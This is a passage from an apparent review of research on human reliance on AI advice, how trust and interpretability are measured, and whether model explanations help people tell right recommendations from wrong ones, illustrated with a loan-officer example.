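The officer seems to have relied on the model too little, because she would have been right more often if she had always followed it. Yet she also seems to have relied on it too much, since 16 of her 24 final errors came from accepting wrong advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) attribute this kind of contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which combines how often people follow a model with how well they choose when to follow it.

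They define someone's reliance level as the probability that she takes the model's answer when it differs from her own. For the officer, this is 18 out of 30 disagreements, or 60 per cent. They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often she and the model are each right in each kind of case, and chooses between their two answers. The appropriate reliance level is how often this decision-maker would side with the model.

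Suppose 18 of the 30 disagreements are about salaried applicants and 12 are about self-employed ones, and nothing else in the files helps show who is right. The model is right in 16 of the disagreements about salaried applicants but only 4 of those about self-employed ones. A rational decision-maker would follow the model for salaried applicants and the officer for self-employed ones. She would settle 16 + 8 = 24 disagreements correctly and be right on 84 of the 100 applications.

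She would also side with the model in 18 of the 30 disagreements, as often as the officer did. The officer's reliance level was therefore appropriate, and she lost 8 cases only because she followed the model on the wrong applicants. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, using "discrimination" to mean telling cases apart, not prejudice. By contrast, a colleague who accepted every recommendation would be right on 80 applications, the most possible at a reliance level of 100 per cent, so the 4 cases by which she falls short of 84 are all reliance loss.

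In general, let R be the rational decision-maker's score, Rᵐ the best possible score at the person's own reliance level, and B the score she actually achieved. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by Δ, the amount by which R exceeds the better of the person alone and the model alone:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ and discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ.

| | R | Rᵐ | B | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
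|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 84 | 84 | 76 | 0 | 2 |
| Her colleague | 84 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |

Here Δ is 84 − 80 = 4, so the officer's discrimination loss is twice what the bank could have gained by combining her judgement with the model's. Her colleague should follow the model less often, while the officer should follow it as often as she does now but on different applicants.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the model too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following the model on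 the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. An experiment like that can hardly show whether people and models do better together.

The method requires estimating how well a rational decision-maker could have done, which is hard when every case is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes that this decision-maker could have known the recorded outcomes, which overstates both how well she could have done and people's discrimination loss. They repeated the calculation with similar cases grouped together and report that their conclusions held.

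*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a 2026 experiment in which explanations raised the share of cases that people handled appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, it found no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Does stated trust predict behaviour?

Questionnaires are much cheaper than experiments of this kind, so it would be convenient if people's answers predicted their behavior. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other, but people's stated trust in a model could still be a useful guide to whether they rely on it.

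Recent evidence suggests a moderate connection between the trust people report and how they behave. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw a language model's verdicts on factual claims and chose whether to use each verdict or do more research. People who reported more trust in the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who reported less relied more on the documents behind them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on the system and how often they followed its advice. Their answers therefore accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The two works describe such similar measures that they probably shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Knowing its officers' questionnaire scores would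 help a bank guess who follows the model most, but the guess would often be wrong.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who reported more trust were more likely to switch to the model's answer when it was right, but less likely to keep their own when the model was wrong. Both effects were small, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05. They are consistent with trust making people follow advice more often without helping them choose which advice to follow. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after judging the reviews, so following the advice may also have led them to report more trust.

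Some researchers measure trust by people's choices instead of questionnaires. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) cite complaints that self-reports are unreliable and that people misread the rating scales. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices and then, for a further set of houses, to choose whether they or the AI should make the estimate. They treat choosing the AI as "demonstrated trust". But when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, people in every group, including the one that had received no explanations, chose the AI most of the time. They may have done so just because they realised their own guesses would be poor, and not because they thought any better of the AI.

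Economists measure trust between people with a game in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Some researchers have put an AI in the second player's place, but Everett and colleagues doubt that the game carries over well, because an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does.

### Missing definitions and missing risk

Researchers sometimes compare results from studies that used the same term but measured different things. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, one early study of trust calibration defined it by people's behaviour (how much they rely on a system), whereas Lee and Moray (1994) defined it by their attitude (how much they trust the system). Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) surveyed experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that many did not define trust, or left out the vulnerability that most definitions require. Benk and colleagues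 (2024) analysed more than two decades of empirical work and found a shortage of theories suited to particular settings and a heavy dependence on exploratory methods.

Researchers who measure reliance instead of trust still disagree about how to classify people's behaviour. Raees and Papangelis found three classification schemes in their 22 experiments. The officer and the model were both wrong on 10 applications. These count as over-reliance in one scheme and as "detrimental reliance" in another, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude them.

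Participants in most of these experiments also had very little at risk. In 20 of the 22 experiments, they were novices, often recruited online for small payments, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. Schemmer and colleagues paid their participants €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, so accepting one piece of bad advice cost 12 cents. That is probably too little to count as the risk that Jacovi and Miller's definition of trust requires. A loan officer who could lose her bonus or her job might answer the questionnaire differently and check the model's advice more carefully.

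## How is interpretability measured?

Researchers measure trust by questioning people about a system or watching them use it. Interpretability is harder to start measuring because the word covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others. A loan officer might be able to recompute a credit score by hand without knowing what half the inputs mean. She might also find an explanation of the score clear even though it has little to do with how the model computed it.

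### Three levels of transparency

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp the whole model at once, which in practice means being able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton adds that the size of a model and the computation needed for one prediction can differ greatly. A decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, may contain 1,023 questions if it is ten levels deep, but it uses only ten of them for each case. A person could easily trace one decision without being able to grasp the whole tree.

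A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might hold all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. But even a parameter with an obvious meaning can mislead. Lipton points out that a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

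Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. But nobody can guarantee that the methods used to train deep networks will work on a new problem.

Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but Lipton denies that they are more interpretable in general. Suppose a bank's linear model uses 2,000 engineered inputs, such as the ratio of an applicant's largest debt to her average winter income. Checking one score takes 2,000 multiplications, and many of the inputs mean nothing to a loan officer. A small neural network with five ordinary inputs and four internal units has 29 parameters and needs only 24 multiplications. The officer could work through it in a few minutes, though she might have no idea what the internal units represent. Lipton argues that people do face this choice between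 a linear model with complicated inputs and a network with simple ones, because linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as networks that use nearly raw data.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Post-hoc explanations may be useful even if the model has none of these forms of transparency. Lipton describes four kinds.

- **Text.** McAuley and Leskovec built a recommender system that explains why a product suits a customer by showing characteristic words from product reviews.
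- **Visualisation.** Mordvintsev and colleagues altered pictures to increase the activity of chosen units in an image classifier. Dog faces appeared all over some pictures, probably because the training data contained so many animals.
- **Local explanation.** A saliency map highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, instead fits a small linear model that imitates the original one for cases close to the one in question.
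- **Explanation by example.** A model can report which past cases it represents most similarly to the new one, much as doctors refer to case studies.

Lipton thinks that if people are interpretable at all, it is in the post-hoc sense, since how they make decisions may differ from how they explain them. He asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which property they mean. Researchers can show directly that a model is transparent, but for a post-hoc explanation they need to state an objective and show that the explanation achieves it.

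### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to evaluate interpretability. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task with the people who do it, for example by checking whether doctors make better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with those from explanations written by people. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, often with lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to find than doctors. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity, such as the number of rules in a model, as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation.

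The simpler evaluations depend on assumptions that only the more demanding ones can check. Counting a model's rules is a useful measure only if someone has already shown that people better understand models with fewer rules, and testing people on a simplified task is informative only if the task keeps what matters about the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat both assumptions as open problems. They propose building a large table of how well each method works on each real task, which could reveal what the tasks and methods have in common. They admit that filling each cell would require a demanding experiment.

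Two fairly strong links do not guarantee that the formal score says anything about the real task. If the formal score has a correlation of a with the simplified task, which has a correlation of b with the real one, the correlation between the formal score and the real task can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

This range runs from −0.02 to 1 when a = b = 0.7, and from 0.62 to 1 when a = b = 0.9. To use a formal score, a researcher therefore needs either very strong correlations or a direct comparison with the real task.

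### Size and sparsity

The simplest formal measures count the rules in a list, the levels in a decision tree, or the non-zero weights in a linear model. A linear model with few non-zero weights is called sparse. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) say in their survey *Interpretable Deep Learning* that there is little controversy about calling short rule sets, shallow trees and sparse linear models fully interpretable. They add that even a rule-based model may be too complex to understand if its size is not limited.

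Experiments with people partly support using an explanation's size to measure its interpretability. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), participants checked whether an output was consistent with an input and a set of rules. Any increase in complexity made them slower and less satisfied. But extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them down more than longer lines or repeated terms did, so two explanations with the same number of words could differ in difficulty.

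Suppose the bank's rules keep repeating "debts above half of income and two or more missed payments". The bank could define such an applicant as "stretched" and use that word instead. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) points out that a new concept makes an explanation shorter but gives the reader another idea to process. Counting words would measure the shorter length but miss the extra idea.

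Counts also can't compare models of different kinds. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, meaning typical past cases. And a count measures only how hard a model is to read, so a very short rule list can score well even if it approves people for an irrelevant reason, such as a firm handshake.

### Predicting the model's output

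Simulation tests measure understanding more directly. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. For example, the loan officer might read an explanation of why the model refused an applicant and then predict whether it would still refuse him if he had no missed payments. Her prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

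Tests of how well people can predict a model's output need a baseline. If the model approves 80 per cent of applicants, someone who always predicts approval will be right 80 per cent of the time without understanding the model. Forward simulation, in which people predict the output from the input and an explanation, is also trivial if the explanation names the output. This is one reason to change the input and ask people to predict the new output.

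*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured how well people predicted a model's behaviour before and after they saw explanations. In more than 2,100 responses, LIME helped people predict the model's output on tabular data, both for a given input (forward simulation) and for an altered version of it (counterfactual simulation). On text, no method clearly improved both. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with counterfactual simulation, so asking people which explanations they like is a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help.

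Researchers now apply these tests to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare a language model's explanations of itself with descriptions in words of which inputs were influential. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and other language models as predictors. Using language models is cheaper, but it brings back the baseline problem. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), they can bypass the explanation. If a language model can guess the answer from the question alone, its success is no evidence that the explanation would help a person.

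### Removing the important inputs

An explanation can be easy to understand but unfaithful, meaning it does not match what the model computes. Li and colleagues insist on checking an explanation method's faithfulness before using it to judge a model. They imagine two image classifiers, one that relies on the object in the picture and one that relies on the background. A faithful method would show what each one relies on, although people would find the first classifier easier to understand. Checking faithfulness is difficult because researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with the method's output.

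In a deletion test, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. If an explanation ranks missed payments as the main influence on a credit score, replacing that entry with an average value should change the score more than replacing an entry chosen at random.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that the output may also change because the model never saw such altered inputs in training. A classifier may mislabel a photograph with half its pixels blacked out, whichever pixels are missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this with a procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It removes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest from every training and test picture, trains a new model on what remains,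 and repeats the training five times. If the new models lose more accuracy than models retrained with random pixels removed, the highest-ranked pixels were informative.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports this test on small photographs. For three popular methods, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Four others did much better, but two of these may have scored best because they produce smooth maps. Once smoothed, the map from a third method did about as well as those two.

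Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose the credit model relies on savings and not on job titles, though the two are correlated. An explanation that names savings is then faithful. But if the bank deletes savings and retrains, the new model can use job titles instead and lose almost no accuracy, which makes the explanation look wrong. ROAR measures how much information the removed inputs carried that the remaining ones lack, which may differ from how much the original model used them.

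### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps by changing the model instead of the input. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back one layer at a time. At each step they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original map. Randomising the parameters removes what the network learned, so a map that explains the original network should change substantially.

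In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures. Their network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training pictures, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Two methods passed these tests: the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed, and so did a method that combines it with GradCAM. Their maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's parameters.

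The results for two other methods depended on the measure used to compare the maps. One method multiplies the gradient by the input, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients at points between a blank input and the real one. Even after several layers were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the prediction, had changed so much that the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. The visual similarity comes partly from the input. If a handwritten digit has a black background with pixel values of zero, multiplying by the gradient gives zero there whatever the network has learned, so the digit's shape remains.

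Some of the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in a picture without using a trained model. People who see a bird's outline may assume that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that looking at the maps is not enough to tell whether they depend on the model.

Like the intervention test for warranted trust, this check changes the target and looks for a change in the proxy. It can rule out a method more easily than it can show that one is faithful. A program that used the model's parameters to generate a meaningless random pattern would pass, because the pattern would change whenever the parameters did.

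Even when a method fails the test, the choice of pictures may be the cause. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. If a picture contains only one object, many methods will highlight it whether or not the network has learned anything, so the original test's results may depend as much on the pictures as on the method. Researchers still use the check, for example on a newer type of image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

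### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Such disagreement may mean that some of the methods don't reveal how a model works.

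The data scientists cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same credit score as follows:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (lowers score) | Missed payments (lowers score) |
| 2 | Income (raises score) | Debt ratio (lowers score) |
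| 3 | Debt ratio (lowers score) | Income (lowers score) |
| 4 | Age of account (raises score) | Postcode (lowers score) |

The lists share three features out of four, so feature agreement is 0.75. Missed payments is the only feature with the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.25. Missed payments and debt ratio have the same direction in both, so sign agreement is 0.5. Signed rank agreement, which requires the same rank and direction, is 0.25. The other two measures compare the order of user-selected features, using either a rank correlation or the share of feature pairs in the same order.

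Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about American defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but they counted the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would average 0.71. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, agreed closely when ranking regions of photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

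Two explanation methods can disagree about a model and both be faithful to it, because they may measure different things. Suppose a credit score rises by 3 points for each year at the applicant's address and by 1 point for each year with the bank. An applicant has spent one year at her address and ten with the bank. The gradient ranks the address first, because another year there would add more points. Gradient times input ranks the bank first, because it has contributed 10 points to her score and the address only 3.

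Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, and that gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Adebayo and colleagues show that for a linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad are identical, while integrated gradients reduces to a form of gradient times input. These relationships probably explain part of the pattern.

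People who use the explanations may not know which question each method answers. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them. Users would then face less conflict, but agreement produced by training is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

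### Simplified tasks and real ones

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested the link between simplified and real tasks. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanation was four pictures of similar meals for half of the meals, and a list of the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

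In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions, a forward simulation task. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice and explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Judging the meal: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
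| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who simulated the AI by predicting its decisions trusted it more when it showed similar meals, while people who did the real task of judging the meals trusted it more when it listed ingredients. On the real task, people were much better at catching the AI's mistakes when it showed similar meals. The simulation scores did not help in choosing between the explanations, and trust on the real task was misleading because it was higher with ingredient lists.

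Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the simplified task forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore them. In a small follow-up, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them pay more attention.

The differences in trust were small, though Buçinca and colleagues report repeating both experiments with the same main results. Their real task was fairly artificial, because paid online participants had no need to know how much fat was in the pictured food. The experiments show that a researcher cannot assume the results of a simulation test will carry over, even to a task with the same pictures and nearly the same explanations, but they do not show that simulation tests are useless.

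### Claims about the inside of language models

Many researchers try to explain language models by finding features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to a concept, and circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers can score a written description of a feature by testing how well it predicts when the feature will be active in new text. But Heap and colleagues (2025) found that these scores can be high even on random structure. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and argues that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports.

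Judea Pearl's causal ladder can be used to separate three kinds of claim about a model. Suppose researchers want to know why a language model refuses harmful requests. If they find that a pattern of activity predicts refusal, they have found an association. If they change the pattern and the model refuses more often, they have evidence from an intervention. A counterfactual claim would be that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it actually answered, which requires further assumptions about what stays fixed. Evidence of one kind does not establish a claim higher up the ladder. Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, because other parts of the model might produce the same effect.

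In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5 per cent of claims used wording that could suggest more than the method had shown. For example, a paper might report that a model "encodes" a concept when the researchers had only predicted the concept from the model's activity. Excluding cases that rested on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", lowers the figure to 47 per cent. Language models did most of the labelling, and ratings from seven of them agreed only moderately on the size of the gap between wording and evidence. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

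Nanda and colleagues (2025) defend a more pragmatic approach: judging methods by how well they do on proxy tasks, chosen because success on them should help with an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if the method has found something that matters beyond that task's data. They cite work from 2025 in which probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal features) failed under distribution shift.

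## Do explanations help people trust the right predictions?

An explanation helps a loan officer if it leads her to accept more of the model's right recommendations or fewer of its wrong ones. If it makes her accept more of both, she relies on the model more but judges it no better. Researchers can tell these effects apart only if they know which recommendations were wrong and record whether people accepted each one. Many experiments just ask people how much they trust the model, and explanations look more helpful in these experiments than in those that count mistakes.

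### One model, four displays

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) is the closest direct test of interpretability as a proxy for trust, because it changed how people saw a model while keeping its predictions almost the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 1,250 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks and asked them to estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood. One group worked unaided. The others had help from a linear model that used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. Everyone could see all eight facts about each flat. The two-input and eight-input versions gave the same rounded predictions for every flat but one, so differences in behaviour had to come from the display.

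For each of twelve flats, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The guess tested whether they could simulate the model. The gap between its prediction and their final estimate showed how closely they followed it.

The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Their predicted price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms was therefore $700,000 higher than for the same flat with one bathroom.

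Participants who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. On the ten ordinary flats, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs, although copying the model would have made participants more accurate on average. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's largest mistake. They stayed closer to its inflated prediction for the three-bathroom flat than people who could not see the weights.

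People said they were slightly more confident in the two-input model with visible weights than in the eight-input black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates strayed equally far from both models' predictions. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. The difference in confidence disappeared, but the results for simulation, following and the three-bathroom flat recurred. Someone who had asked only about confidence in the first experiment might have concluded that transparency builds trust.

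### Why visible weights hid the mistake

The researchers ran two more experiments to find the reason. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The display did not significantly affect how much they relied on the model's advice. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

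In the 2021 version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first two experiments, participants had just guessed the model's prediction. Those who understood the model well would have guessed a high price for the unusual flats, and may then have stuck close to that guess. Alternatively, the weights may have taken up so much attention that people missed the unusual number of bathrooms.

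The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and showed some participants a message pointing out that a flat was unusual. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights again did worse at correcting the model, but this difference disappeared among those who got it. Sticking to an initial guess cannot fully explain the problem, because it returned when participants made no guess. Overload fits better, and it also fits a pattern the researchers noticed afterwards in the first two experiments. People who saw all eight weights were worse than the other groups at simulating the model, strayed further from its predictions and made larger errors.

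Participants in the first three experiments received a fixed fee regardless of how accurate their estimates were, and a professional valuer with money at stake might study the weights more carefully. The evidence about mistakes also comes from only two flats. Even so, if a bank chose its credit model because officers could predict its scores, it would have no good reason to expect them to notice when the scores were wrong.

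### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose law school questions Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, also had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The AI's advice improved their decisions, but explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Earlier studies had reported gains from explanations, mostly where the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In such cases, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even an explanation that gives no clue about when the AI is wrong. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing an AI about as accurate as the participants.

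Kaur and colleagues (2020), whose study Jacovi and Miller cited, watched 11 data scientists use two interpretability tools and surveyed 197. One tool, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The other builds generalised additive models, the type of readable model that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the data scientists over-trusted and misused both tools. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

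The broadest of these earlier studies, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference. An average over so many tasks and kinds of explanation could hide some that help. Still, the result suggests that adding an explanation without considering how people will use it is not a dependable way to improve decisions.

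### Studies in which trust ratings rose

Two newer studies found that explanations raise the trust people report. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people played a loan-approval game with two AIs. One was about 90 per cent accurate, and the other, trained on partly scrambled answers, was about 65 per cent accurate. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with more detailed explanations, and 4.22 when people could ask the AI questions such as what would have changed its decision.

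This is weak evidence, because there were only 15 participants and each saw one kind of explanation, leaving about four people for each average. The paper also gives the number of loan applications as 5 in one place and 15 for each AI in another. The study used a good AI and a bad one, so it could have applied Jacovi and Miller's intervention test, in which a useful explanation should widen the gap between people's trust in each, but Sunny's averages combine the two AIs. He does remark that participants were more accepting of the bad AI when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, which is worrying if the aim is calibrated trust.

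Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) ran a larger and more careful experiment in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* They noted that the charts produced by explanation methods are hard to read, and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, explain them in plain English. The charts covered seven cases, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each of the 128 participants saw every chart both with and without the text, and rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding the model and one about trusting its prediction.

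The text raised average understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience using such charts gained the most. In a statistical analysis, the increase in understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust, though Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they neither manipulated nor objectively tested understanding. Some participants may have felt they understood the model better without being able to predict what it would do.

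The researchers had also instructed the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. Participants read in its text on circuit boards that such heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and faulty boards) from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. They may have trusted the prediction more because of this record, which they could have learned without any explanation of the chart.

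Participants made no decisions in this experiment, so it cannot show whether they would have trusted right predictions more than wrong ones. It does support the claim that people trust models more when they feel they understand them, which is the first of the two meanings of "interpretability is a proxy for trust". But explanations can be made to mislead their readers, and a trust rating would not reveal this.

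### Handing the decision to the AI

Measuring behaviour avoids some of the problems with ratings, but relying on a system more is not necessarily better. In the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, some participants received a point counterfactual, which gives one set of changes that would have lowered the AI's prediction by €50,000. Others received an interval counterfactual, which gives ranges instead, such as a living area between 80 and 90 square metres. A third group saw an importance score for each feature, and a control group saw no explanation.

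When participants could see all the facts about a house, only the interval group let the AI make the estimate significantly more often than the control group did. In an earlier stage, when participants saw the AI's prediction and its explanation together, the interval group's own estimates were also closer to the true prices than the control group's. But when participants had to simulate the AI by predicting its output for new houses, no group did significantly better than another.

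Röber and colleagues call interval explanations superior to the other two kinds, but they found no statistically significant differences between the three. Only the group given interval explanations differed significantly from the control group, which is weaker evidence of superiority than a significant difference between the explanation groups would be.

People also tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so handing more estimates to the AI probably helped. Telling people "the AI is usually better than you" might have had the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that they would have had to vary the AI's accuracy and see whether people's choices followed to find out whether the interval group trusted it for good reasons.

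### Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

Warren and colleagues measured the use of right and wrong advice separately. Each participant assessed eight claims, and the language model's verdict was wrong on half of them. Before accepting a verdict or asking for more research, participants could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group received reasons for the verdict, another received reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

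| Explanation | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |

All three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, and about equally well. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted verdicts or on how much they said they trusted the system. But people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the verdict alone.

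The documents probably account for much of this. In trial sessions, people were so focused on reading them that they ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the task and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. In the main experiment, 83 per cent of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent of the other two groups. The explanations may therefore have saved people some reading without making their choices noticeably worse. That would be a benefit, but a different one from helping them spot mistakes.

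The experiment is less informative about whether stated trust predicts reliance. Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation between the two overall, but a negative one within each of the three groups. The groups differed so little in trust and reliance that these results can hardly both be right.

### Professionals at their own work

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested eight professionals with at least four years' experience on their everyday work of marking arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings of patients. In some sessions, an AI suggested where the arousals were. In others, it also showed its confidence and the signals that had influenced it most. The professionals either had this help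 from the start or marked the recording themselves and then used the AI to review their work.

The eight participants rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 on a ten-point scale without explanations and 8.8 with them. They rated their confidence in their own unaided work at 8.4. All eight said the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions.

Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations improved performance in the review sessions by about 30 per cent. They divided each person's F1 score, which combines the share of marks that are correct (precision) with the share of real events found (recall), by the AI's F1 score on the same recording. The average ratio was 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without. But each type of session used a different recording, and the AI scored lower on the one with explanations (0.66 against 0.75), which raises the ratio. The professionals' own scores were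 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a difference of about 13 per cent, and some of that may be because one recording was easier than the other.

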